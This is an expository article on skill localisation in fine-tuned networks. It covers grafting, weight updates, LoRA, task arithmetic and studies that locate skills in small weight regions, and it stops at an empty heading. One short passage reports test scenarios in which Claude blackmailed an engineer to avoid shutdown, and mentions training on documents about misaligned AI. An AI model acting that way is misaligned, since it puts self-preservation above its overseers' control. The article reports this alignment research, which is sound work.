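# Skill localisation and mode connectivity in fine-tuned neural networks

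## Fine-tuning, weight updates and the question of surface change

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network on a narrower task or style of behaviour. Developers use it to turn a general language model, which continues any text, into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and works through mathematics problems. Two lines of research examine what this training does inside the network. Researchers on skill localisation look for a small set of weights that is enough to carry the new skill. Researchers on mode connectivity look for paths from one trained network to another along which all the models perform equally well.

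Both lines of research bear on the suspicion that fine-tuning is a surface change, one that alters which of its existing abilities a model uses, and when, but not the abilities themselves. This matters to people who train models to behave safely, because a surface change may be undone. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment as a current need of safety work at the AI company Anthropic.

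### Weights, loss and the stages of training

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers. Most of them are entries in matrices. A layer receives a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W and passes the result Wx on to further steps. For example, the smaller version of Olmo 3, a language model whose makers published every stage of its training, has about seven billion weights in 32 layers. Its width is 4,096 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), which means that 4,096 numbers represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as it passes through the network. The attention matrices, which bring in information from earlier tokens, therefore each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

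Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs on its training data. For a language model, the loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. At each step, the training program calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate controls how far the weights move.

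Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text, then went through two much shorter stages on selected material. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. For a prompt x and example answer y, training raises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the tokens of y, where P is the probability of each answer token given the prompt and the answer so far. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data, but in SFT usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss.

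In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers rather than copying examples, and a reward strengthens or weakens them. In the recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, the reward comes from a fixed rule that checks the answer, whereas older recipes used a second network trained to predict human preferences. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the settings for one such run, on a one-billion-weight model from the earlier Olmo 2 series. The run scores each answer relative to others in its group, makes better answers more probable and worse ones less probable, and adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. At any single step, RL can only work with answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. This is one reason to suspect a surface change, though the range of answers can shift considerably over thousands of steps.

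Many recipes add a stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO) between SFT and RL. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Some studies count it as a form of RL, although the answers need not come from the model itself.

Fine-tuning is shorter than pretraining and usually uses lower learning rates. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, the larger Olmo 3 took about 47 days for the base model and about 9 for the later stages. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, put the usual fine-tuning learning rate at one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average. In the Olmo 2 run, the learning rate started at 3 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and stayed at 5 × 10⁻⁷ for RL, sixty times lower. These figures don't establish how much the model changes, because many tiny steps in one direction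 add up.

### The weight update

Write all the weights of the pretrained model as one long list θ₀, and the weights after fine-tuning as θ₁. The weight update is the difference, entry by entry:

Δ = θ₁ − θ₀

Adding Δ to the pretrained weights gives back the fine-tuned model exactly. One can also add half of Δ, subtract it, or add only chosen entries and leave the other weights at their pretrained values. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) calls this last operation grafting. If a model was trained in several stages, Δ depends on which two checkpoints one subtracts. The update from RL alone is usually measured from the SFT model.

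*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) showed that subtracting a fine-tuning update from the original model can reduce the behaviour that adding it increases. Fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a scaled copy of that update from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, with little loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A random change of the same magnitude in each layer left the share at 4.8%, which suggests that an update's effect depends heavily on its direction and is hard to predict from its size alone.

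The loss can be pictured as a landscape over a space with one dimension per weight. Each setting of the weights is a point in that space, and the loss is the height at that point. Pretraining moves the weights downhill to θ₀. Fine-tuning uses a new loss, which defines a different landscape over the same space, and moves the weights downhill from θ₀ on that landscape. Δ is the vector from θ₀ to the fine-tuned weights. Between two models fine-tuned from the same θ₀, the loss may stay low or rise into a barrier.

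### What "small" can mean

Reports that fine-tuning makes a small change to the weights can mean several different things, which a single matrix can illustrate. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. If fine-tuning changes only the diagonal, which runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, it changes 4,096 entries, or 0.024% of the total. This update is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero.

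A change can also be built from a column of 4,096 numbers, u, and a row of 4,096 numbers, v, by adding uᵢ times vⱼ to the entry in row i and column j. If neither list contains a zero, every entry of the matrix changes. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such column-times-row products that add up to it, so this change has rank one, the lowest possible for any nonzero change. The diagonal change has rank 4,096, the highest possible, if none of its 4,096 values is zero.

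The two changes also differ in which inputs they affect. The rank-one change adds u to the output in proportion to the input's component along v. Inputs with no component along v produce the same output as before, and they make up a 4,095-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional input space. The diagonal change alters very few weights, but it changes the output for every nonzero input.

| Change to the matrix | Entries altered | Rank | Numbers needed to write it down |
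|---|---|---|---|
| A separate non-zero value added to each diagonal entry | 4,096 (0.024%) | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| The same non-zero value added to each diagonal entry | 4,096 (0.024%) | 4,096 | 1 |
| One column pattern times one row pattern, no zeros | 16,777,216 (100%) | 1 | 8,192 |

The last column of the table gives another measure of "small", the length of the description the change needs. A sparse change can be described briefly only if its positions follow a rule, as those on the diagonal do. Naming one arbitrary position among 16,777,216 takes 24 bits, more than the 16 bits that commonly store the value itself.

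Real updates can also be sparse without being low-rank. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after RL, counting DPO as RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, within a small numerical tolerance. In the four models whose ranks they report, however, the changes to individual matrices had an average rank above 99% of the maximum. These updates look more like the diagonal than the rank-one pattern. SFT updates were dense, with only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

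LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, builds on the rank-one pattern. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and trains only two added matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx, with a constant scaling on the added part. For the matrix above, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, so their product has rank at most r. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, which makes the model identical to the pretrained one when training begins. After training, the scaled product can be added into W₀, and the merged model needs no more computation than the original. With r = 8, the method trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4%, but it may still alter every entry of the merged matrix, so a small number of trained parameters is not evidence that few weights changed.

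On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. With rank four, and only two kinds of attention matrix adapted, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They adapted only attention matrices, whereas *BaLoRA* (2026) describes LoRA as placing a pair of low-rank matrices in each linear layer of the network. LoRA's success means that a low-rank update is sufficient for many tasks, but not that ordinary fine-tuning produces one, because LoRA restricts training to low-rank updates.

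### Three claims inside "surface change"

The best-known form of the suspicion is the superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023, on which a model learns almost everything in pretraining and later training mostly selects a format. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that its key words, "knowledge" and "capabilities" among them, have no precise definition, so that supporters and critics have argued past each other. At least three testable claims travel under the name of surface change:

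- Fine-tuning adds little information to the model.
- Old abilities remain underneath the new behaviour and return quickly with further training.
- The new behaviour does not carry over to situations unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

To test whether fine-tuning adds little information, Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the amount added as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the pretrained weights. Nobody can compute that minimum, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit on it. For some of their tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance, while the models themselves occupy gigabytes.

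It is harder to tell from behaviour whether old abilities remain. Jain and colleagues set out three possible explanations for a case in which, for example, a model stops answering chemistry questions after fine-tuning. Training may have laid a thin transformation over the old ability, deleted it, or strengthened another ability that now takes its place. The model's answers to ordinary questions could look the same in all three cases. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a small image model on eight separate tasks, its average accuracy on them rose from 48.3% to 90.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. Those figures alone don't show whether the old ability was lost or only covered over. A better test is to retrain the model on a little of the old material and count the steps until the ability returns. A return after only a few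 steps suggests that much of it was still there.

Testing the claim about unfamiliar situations requires cases that differ from the training data, and the result can depend on which training data was used. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's model Claude from misbehaving in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on similar dilemmas lowered misbehaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma, worked as well on the test and better in a broader assessment. Since the new behaviour spread further with one dataset than with the other, narrowness cannot be a fixed property of fine-tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a narrow effect from training on documents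 about misaligned AI before the usual fine-tuning. The documents worsened the model's behaviour in settings close to their content, but not in more realistic chat and agent tests, and the effect tended to vanish after later training in reasoning.

Each claim can be true without the others. An instruction to set every weight to zero fits in a few bytes and so adds almost no information, yet it destroys every ability the model had. An instruction to reverse the sign of the scores from which a language model picks its next token is just as short. It leaves all the earlier computation intact, and a second reversal restores the model completely, but until then the model behaves differently on practically every input. By contrast, a model that memorises a telephone directory of a million random seven-digit numbers has to absorb nearly three megabytes of information, because random digits can't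 be compressed. But it may still be able to use French and do arithmetic, and what it has learned won't help with numbers that aren't in the directory.

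## Finding a learned skill in a few thousand weights

Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight in a model, but the new skill may not depend on all of those changes. Panigrahi and colleagues, who introduced the term skill localisation in 2023, tested this by undoing most of the changes and measuring the model's accuracy. In small language models trained on narrow classification tasks, they could reset all but about one weight in ten thousand and usually lose less than four points.

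### Grafting and the search for a mask

A mask γ is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, with ones for the weights that keep their fine-tuned values. Those weights form the region, and the grafted model is

θ(γ) = γ ⊙ θ₁ + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ₀ = θ₀ + γ ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. No training follows the copying, so every weight in the grafted model has a value that it already had in one of the two originals.

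Pruning, unlike grafting, sets the unselected weights to zero. When Panigrahi and colleagues pruned their fine-tuned models, even masks that kept 90% of the weights preserved none of the skill unless the remaining weights were retrained. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) also uses masks to remove weights from a fine-tuned model, so its masks don't show where fine-tuning put a skill. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses "grafting" in a different sense, to mean fitting a whole LoRA update on a base model and adding it to the instruction-tuned version, without selecting weights.

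A good region has to contain few weights, and the grafted model has to do almost as well on the task as the fully fine-tuned one. Finding the best region of a given size would mean comparing an astronomical number of masks, and gradient descent can't search among them directly, because a mask entry jumps from zero to one with nothing in between. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore give each weight a real number Sᵢ and pass it through the sigmoid function, σ(S) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any number into one between zero and one. They also begin from a starting mask, γ_base, which marks the weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning. The full mask is

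γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S)

At the start, every σ(Sᵢ) is close to zero, so γ is close to γ_base. Raising Sᵢ removes weight i from the region if it was in the starting mask and adds it otherwise. In the main experiments, the starting mask held the top 0.001% of weights, and 100 gradient steps on S, with the model's weights fixed, produced regions of at most 0.01%. The regions stay small because the search is short and starts from a small mask, as the loss has no penalty on region size.

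The chain rule shows which weights the search brings in. For a weight outside the starting mask, the derivative of the loss L with respect to Sᵢ is

σ′(Sᵢ) · Δᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ

The product of the last two factors estimates how much the loss would change if that weight took its fine-tuned value. Whether a weight enters the region therefore depends on how sensitive the loss is to it, as well as on how far it moved. This helps explain why the search did much better than simply taking the weights that moved most, especially for very small regions. The factor σ′(Sᵢ) is nearly zero at the start, which is probably one reason the search needed a learning rate of ten million.

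The search uses examples of the task, so the choice of mask can encode some information about the task. But the skill can't be recovered from just any set of weights, since random regions of the same size gave far lower accuracy.

### Accuracy and calibration

The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019 that predicts missing words. It has about 85 million weights, not counting the embeddings that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Panigrahi and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and fine-tuned the model separately on 13 tasks. Seven tasks involve a single text, such as judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) or sorting news by topic (AG News), and six involve a pair, such as deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) or whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and MNLI). Each task was worded as a prompt with a gap for the model to fill.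 The training sets had 64 or 4,096 examples per class, and the results are averages over five random draws of the data.

| Tasks | Examples per class | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, grafted | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 64 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 11.0 | 7.2 |
| Single sentence | 4,096 | 92.0% | 91.3% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Sentence pair | 64 | 73.3% | 70.6% | 25.3 | 17.5 |
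| Sentence pair | 4,096 | 84.3% | 80.9% | 13.2 | 3.6 |

Every grafted model kept the fine-tuned values of fewer than 8,500 weights. With the larger training sets, the grafted and fine-tuned models gave the same answer on 95.2% of single-sentence test examples and 88.9% of sentence-pair examples. They disagreed on about one sentence-pair example in nine, but their average accuracy on those tasks differed by only 3.4 points. The grafted model was sometimes right where the fine-tuned one was wrong. For two paraphrase tasks, the averages use the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, instead of accuracy.

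Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Answers are grouped by the probability the model gave them, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A model that is 99% confident in every answer but right 88% of the time has an error of 11 percentage points. The fine-tuned models had reached 100% accuracy on their training data and were overconfident on new examples. A sparse graft can't fit the training data perfectly, so resetting most of the weights also removed much of the overconfidence.

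Panigrahi and colleagues varied the size of the region on four tasks. The average calibration error rose from 2.2 with 0.01% of the weights to 3.6 with 1% and 8.6 with the whole update. But training few weights is not enough to produce good calibration, since LoRA updates that trained about 0.05% of the weights had an average error of 7.3, compared with 2.7 for grafts of that size.

Grafts also did better than fine-tuned models on some unfamiliar data. A model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 62.1% on a two-label version of SNLI, and its graft scored 80.1%. A model fine-tuned on opinions in news articles scored 74.2% on Yelp reviews, and its graft scored 83.7%. Grafting helped little or not at all when the new data resembled the old, as with film reviews from two sources. Panigrahi and colleagues take the improvements as a sign that the region captures the "core" of the skill. But grafts may do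 better just because they stay closer to the pretrained weights and so lose less of the model's generality. The researchers also tested a weighted average of all the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, which keeps the model close to its pretrained weights too. Grafting did better on one pair of datasets and averaging on another, so at least part of the benefit doesn't depend on finding a special region.

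### How much of the skill comes back

The main claim of the 2023 work is that the region recovers more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. This figure is a ratio of two accuracies, so it includes answers the model could have got right by guessing. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, the graft scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%, a ratio of 96%. Guessing would score 50%, so the graft kept 34.7 of the fine-tuned model's 38 points above chance, or 91%.

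| Model and task | Examples per class | Fine-tuned | Grafted | Share of accuracy | Share of gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 4,096 | 88.0% | 84.7% | 96% | 91% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 4,096 | 81.8% | 78.0% | 95% | 92% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 64 | 76.5% | 72.1% | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-2, QNLI | 4,096 | 81.9% | 79.8% | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-2, MNLI | 4,096 | 72.3% | 67.6% | 93% | 88% |

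Even a comparison with chance can overstate how much of the skill a graft recovers, because a pretrained model with a good prompt often does better than guessing. On AG News, which has four topics, guessing would score 25%, but a graft of random weights scored 65.8%, which must be close to the pretrained model's own score. The learned graft scored 91.1% and full fine-tuning 92.7%. Measured from 65.8%, the grafted region accounts for about 94% of the accuracy that fine-tuning added, whereas the ratio of the two accuracies would suggest 98%.

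With 64 examples per class, RoBERTa fell short of 95% on SNLI, the question-sorting task TREC and the paraphrase task MRPC, even on the original measure. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that writes text one token at a time, needed regions five times as dense, at 0.05% or up to 42,500 weights. With 4,096 examples per class, it still missed 95% on SNLI, MNLI and MRPC. A few thousand weights still carry most of the skill on nearly all these tasks, but the part they miss is larger than the main finding suggests, especially on tasks that require comparing two sentences.

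Enlarging the region recovers the rest of the accuracy only slowly. On QNLI with 4,096 examples per class, accuracy rose from 84.7% with 0.01% of the weights to 86.0% with 0.1% and 86.5% with 1%. Making the region a hundred times as large closed a little over half the remaining gap to full fine-tuning. Either the rest of the skill is spread over many weights, or the search is poor at finding the weights that hold it.

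More training data required larger regions, though not in proportion. When the number of examples per class rose about tenfold, to as many as 50,000, regions containing 0.03% of the weights were enough to pass the 95% mark on the four datasets tested.

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the small regions partly explain why a model can adjust tens of millions of weights to fit a few thousand examples and still do well on new ones. They prove an upper limit on the gap between training and test loss for a model that retrains only s weights on n examples, and this limit scales roughly as √(s/n). At the sizes in their experiments, the limit is too loose to explain anything. For 5,000 weights of 32 bits each and 8,192 examples, its main term is about 7, while the loss in the theorem can't exceed 1. The gap they measured was around 1%.

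### The AdamW exception

Most of these experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Developers of language models more often use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients can then move about as far as weights with large ones.

When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with AdamW on SST-2 and on QNLI, they found no sparse region that gave good accuracy. They restored the effect by adding, during fine-tuning, a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights. This penalty pulls every weight towards its pretrained value with the same force, however small the change. A weight therefore moves only if that lowers the task loss enough, which concentrates the changes in the sparse region that the mask search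 then finds.

This exception limits how far the main result applies to skills in general. Even with the same model and task, the optimiser can determine whether a few thousand weights are enough to carry the skill. The location of a skill therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

AdamW did leave sparse regions when the model was trained on eight tasks together without a penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that learning several tasks at once encourages a model to keep the skills separate. If so, skills might be easier to localise in models trained on varied data than the single-task failures suggest.

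### Several skills in one model

The eight-task experiments, most of which used SGD, covered sentiment, paraphrase, inference between sentences, and classification. From a single fine-tuned model, Panigrahi and colleagues searched for a separate region for each task, this time starting from an empty mask. To see what each region did for every other task, they used a stricter measure than the ratio of accuracies:

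relative gain = (P_graft − P_pretrained) / (P_fine-tuned − P_pretrained)

Here P is accuracy on the task in question. A value of 1 means the graft recovers all the accuracy that multi-task training added, and 0 means it adds none.

The regions hardly overlapped, and each helped mainly with its own task and closely related ones. For example, the SNLI region helped with MNLI. Some transfer went in only one direction. The region for MRPC, the task of judging whether two news sentences are paraphrases, also helped with identifying paraphrased questions (QQP), but the QQP region did not help with MRPC.

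Panigrahi and colleagues also grafted the union of the regions for a group of tasks all at once. This kept around 70% of the accuracy gains on those tasks and related ones, and much less on others. Ten more gradient steps on the mask raised the figure to about 80%. The search had fitted each region separately, so there was no guarantee that the regions would work together. But losing 20% to 30% of the gain means that the skills interfere even when they occupy different weights.

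How much the regions overlap depends partly on the search. When every search began from the same mask of most-moved weights, the regions overlapped more, and larger starting masks led to more overlap. The pattern of transfer between tasks stayed similar but became weaker. "Almost disjoint" therefore describes the regions that one procedure finds, and other regions might serve the same tasks.

Panigrahi and colleagues also used separate regions to prevent forgetting when training RoBERTa on QNLI, then AG News, then SST-2. Ordinary sequential fine-tuning left QNLI accuracy at 67.5%, against 88.0% for a model trained on QNLI alone. In the grafting version, each new task could change only the weights in its own region that were not already in an earlier task's region. Final accuracy was 86.5% on QNLI, 90.8% on AG News and 92.5% on SST-2.

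The comparison favours grafting, because the procedure rules out forgetting by design. Before the sequence begins, it needs a separate fine-tuning run on each task to find that task's region. At test time, it must also be told which task each input belongs to. For a QNLI question, it resets every weight outside the QNLI region to its pretrained value, so later training can't interfere. The experiment shows that several skills can be stored in a few thousand weights each, but it doesn't produce a single model that has all of them at once.

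### Larger regions and merged models

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, did try to put several skills into one model. Their method finds a region in each fine-tuned model and adds all the regions to the same pretrained model, averaging the changes wherever regions overlap. They simplified the mask search by dropping the starting mask from the formula and adding a direct penalty on size. The search minimises

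L(θ₀ + σ(S) ⊙ Δ) + λ Σ σ(Sᵢ)

and then rounds each σ(Sᵢ) to zero or one. The constant λ sets how strongly the search favours small regions.

He and colleagues used regions holding 1% of the weights, a hundred times the share in the 2023 experiments. On 12 language tasks, grafted RoBERTa models averaged 80.4%, against 81.1% for full fine-tuning. For CLIP, an image model, the average over eight tasks was 89.5%, against 90.5%. With regions of this size, the older mask search did nearly as well on language (80.1%) and somewhat worse on images (87.1%), so the basic result doesn't depend on one version of the search. But they again fine-tuned the RoBERTa models with SGD, so those results don't test the AdamW exception.

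He and colleagues' result on GPT2-XL, a text-writing model with about 1.5 billion weights, is weaker than it looks from the average, which has the graft keeping 95.3% of the fine-tuned model's score. On MMLU, one of the three benchmarks, the fine-tuned model scored 27.3% and the graft 26.4%, a ratio of 97%. But each MMLU question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and there was hardly any skill to recover. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the graft kept 89% of the score. It matched full fine-tuning only on ARC, a set of school science questions, with 47.5% against 47.2%. He and colleagues had to test dozens of public fine-tuned versions of GPT2-XL to find three that clearly beat the original model on their own tasks. They also ran the mask search on substitute datasets to avoid using the test questions, which may have lowered the graft's accuracy.

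As in the 2023 work, the regions for different tasks overlapped little. He and colleagues measured overlap as the number of weights in both regions divided by the number in at least one. It was below 5% for most pairs of tasks and 28% for two sets of film reviews. Two random regions, each containing 1% of the weights, would overlap by about 0.5%, so many of the low figures are still above chance.

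The regions overlapped little but still interfered with one another. Averaging all the weights of the 12 language models gave a merged model with 56.3% accuracy. Stitching together the regions gave 75.9%, still five points below the separate fine-tuned models. On TREC, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 78.2%. Weights in different places act on the same stream of numbers as it passes through the network, so regions can interfere even when they share few weights.

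Panigrahi and colleagues found their regions mostly in the middle layers, and above all in three kinds of weights: the attention matrices that determine what information a token passes on, the first matrix of each feed-forward block, and the LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers flowing through a layer. Yifei He and colleagues report that their regions concentrate in LayerNorm. This must mean that the search picks LayerNorm weights at an unusually high rate. They can't make up most of a region, because RoBERTa-base has only about 37,000 of them in its layers and a region of 1% contains around 850,000 weights.

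### Tests on larger language models

More recent work has applied related methods to language models with billions of weights. Most of these studies choose whole rows, neurons or layers instead of single weights, and their regions contain far more than a few thousand weights.

*Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the original experiment. It applied masks to the SFT updates of four chat models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. The masks switch whole rows and columns of an update on or off, and an entry survives only if both its row and its column are on. In one model with eight billion weights, SFT had raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 47.5% to 100%. With the fine-tuned weights fixed, as in grafting, the search could reach a sparsity of only 28% to 34% before the task loss rose too far. The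 masked models still refused 98% to 99% of the requests.

Lin and colleagues did much better when they trained the weights and the mask together, reaching 81% sparsity while the model still refused 96.5% of the requests. This shows that a compact version of the behaviour exists, but not where ordinary fine-tuning put it, because the extra training moves it. The poor result with fixed weights doesn't prove that the original update was diffuse in the sense of the 2023 work, since a mask made of rows and columns can't pick out a few thousand scattered weights.

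How far an update could be compressed also depended on the behaviour. Lin and colleagues trained the same models to answer "I don't know" to everything, and to write in the style of Shakespeare. The Shakespeare update was the hardest to compress on all four models, with sparsity between 30% and 55%, and compressing it lost much of the style. One model's style score fell from 1.73 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 5. Part of the difference in sparsity comes from the settings, because most runs on other behaviours allowed a larger rise in loss. The comparison is fairer on the smallest model, where refusals and style were both allowed a 1% rise, and sparsity was 74% for refusals and 41% for style. Style may need more of the update because it affects almost every word.

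In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied neurons and attention heads from instruction-tuned Llama models, with 3 to 13 billion weights, into the matching base models. The tasks were instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. They ranked the components by how far each one moved the base model's internal state in the direction associated with obeying the instruction. Testing every neuron in the 3-billion-weight model this way took about 25 hours. A shortcut that multiplies each weight's change by its gradient, a product also used in grafting's mask search, took six seconds and agreed on about 80% of the 1,000 top-ranked neurons. On the largest model, the agreement fell to 49%.

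On the capital-letters task, copying the top-ranked neurons restored much of the behaviour. Copying the most important attention heads restored little, even though removing them from the instruction-tuned model badly damaged its performance, so a component can be necessary for a skill without being enough to transfer it. When Sun and colleagues copied the top 2,000 neurons for one task, that task usually recovered the most, which resembles the task-specific regions in RoBERTa. In the smallest Llama model, though, 2,000 neurons contain about 18 million weights, or roughly 0.6% of the total. The six tasks were the ones for which Sun and colleagues could find a clear internal direction, so harder instructions may behave differently.

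*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) reports more sharing. It selects the 1% of channels (individual numbers in the internal state) that differ most between two related models as they work on mathematics, science or code. Within the Llama 2 family, the selected channels overlapped heavily across different pairs of models. This may partly be because some channels are highly active in all these models, regardless of fine-tuning.

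Grafting can also test when a model uses new weights as it processes a sentence. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films, then switched between pretrained and fine-tuned weights from one token to the next. Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and on the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places gave accuracy close to zero. This reverse test matters because an ordinary graft shows only that a region is enough, not whether the rest of the update would also have been enough. However, the model used the entire update at each chosen token, so the experiment shows more about where in the sentence the model uses a fact than about which weights store it.

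Mathematical reasoning has so far needed the largest grafts. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied blocks of neighbouring layers from reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned models built from the same pretrained model. They chose the layers whose internal representations had shifted most relative to the rest of the network, which was unrelated to where the weights had changed most. The blocks covered 15% to 35% of the layers. Across six models with 3 to 14 billion weights, average accuracy rose by 3.2 points on the mathematics problems used to choose the layers, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. Copying blocks of the same width that shared no layers with the chosen ones lowered accuracy on average. Not every model improved, and two did slightly worse on one of the competition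 sets.

Lee and colleagues also took one block, layers 8 to 14 of Olmo 3, from successive stages of a long run of supervised training in reasoning and copied it into the base model. The gain on the selection problems reached 14.6 points after 20,000 steps, then dropped to 6.9 and 8.0 points for the last two stages, even though the fully trained model kept improving at competition problems. Late in training, these layers may have come to rely on changes elsewhere in the network, which the graft did not include.

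## Whether the location found is special

A successful graft shows that a few thousand fine-tuned weights are enough to give a pretrained model most of a skill. People who say that the skill is located in those weights often mean more than that. They could be making any of four claims:

- The weights are sufficient. Copying their fine-tuned values into the pretrained model gives it the skill.
- The weights are necessary. Returning them to their pretrained values takes the skill away from the fine-tuned model.
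- The weights are unique. No other set of about the same size would work as well.
- The weights do the computing. The model works out the answer there, and doesn't just pass on or amplify a result from somewhere else.

Grafting tests only sufficiency. A test of necessity would reverse the graft by starting from the fine-tuned model and computing θ₁ − γ ⊙ Δ. The two tests can give different results. Suppose fine-tuning strengthens two separate parts of a model, and either part is enough to produce the right answer. Grafting either part will work, so each is sufficient, but neither is necessary or unique.

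A graft can also produce a skill without containing the computation behind it. A pretrained model may already distinguish good film reviews from bad ones internally but make little use of the result when it answers. A few weights that amplify the result would then be enough to produce the skill. This is plausible for grafted regions because they include many LayerNorm weights, which mainly rescale numbers that other weights have produced.

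### How much the choice of positions can encode

Even the claim of sufficiency is open to doubt, because the mask search uses examples of the task and may supply part of the skill itself. The number of bits needed to write down its choice sets a limit on how much it could have learned. For a region of 8,500 weights out of 85 million, that is

log₂ C(85,000,000, 8,500) ≈ 125,000 bits

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. This comes to nearly 15 bits per weight. The fine-tuned values of the same weights, at 16 bits each, take 136,000 bits, so almost half the description of a graft is the list of positions. By comparison, the QNLI training set with 4,096 examples per class has 8,192 yes-or-no labels, which hold at most 8,192 bits. The list of positions has room for about fifteen times as much.

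Choosing which positions to graft could itself teach the model something. The search favours weights for which the product Δᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ is negative. Even if Δ were pure noise, about half of these products would be negative, and a mask that kept only the most negative ones would lower the loss. This would be a crude form of gradient descent, done by selection. So a successful graft doesn't prove that the skill was already in the selected weights.

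The search of Panigrahi and colleagues can learn a lot, even though it takes only 100 gradient steps and starts from a mask of the weights that moved most in fine-tuning. The steps are very large, and the starting mask holds only about 850 weights. For a region of 8,500 weights, the search must therefore choose at least 7,650 positions, which take about 114,000 bits to write down. In the experiments with eight tasks, the search mostly started from an empty mask and chose every position.

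Another reply is that accuracy is measured on test examples that the search never uses. Panigrahi and colleagues add, in their discussion of generalisation, that regions found from different training sets for the same task overlap heavily, though they give no figure. Both points are evidence against the mask memorising its training examples. But the search may still have learned something about the task, which would also produce good accuracy on new examples and probably result in similar weights being selected each time.

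The search's failure on single-task models trained with AdamW is better evidence that selection alone can't build the skill from just any update. However, AdamW may spread the skill over so many small changes that no 8,500 of them are large enough to matter, so the failure doesn't clearly show the limits of what the search can learn.

### Masks over random weights

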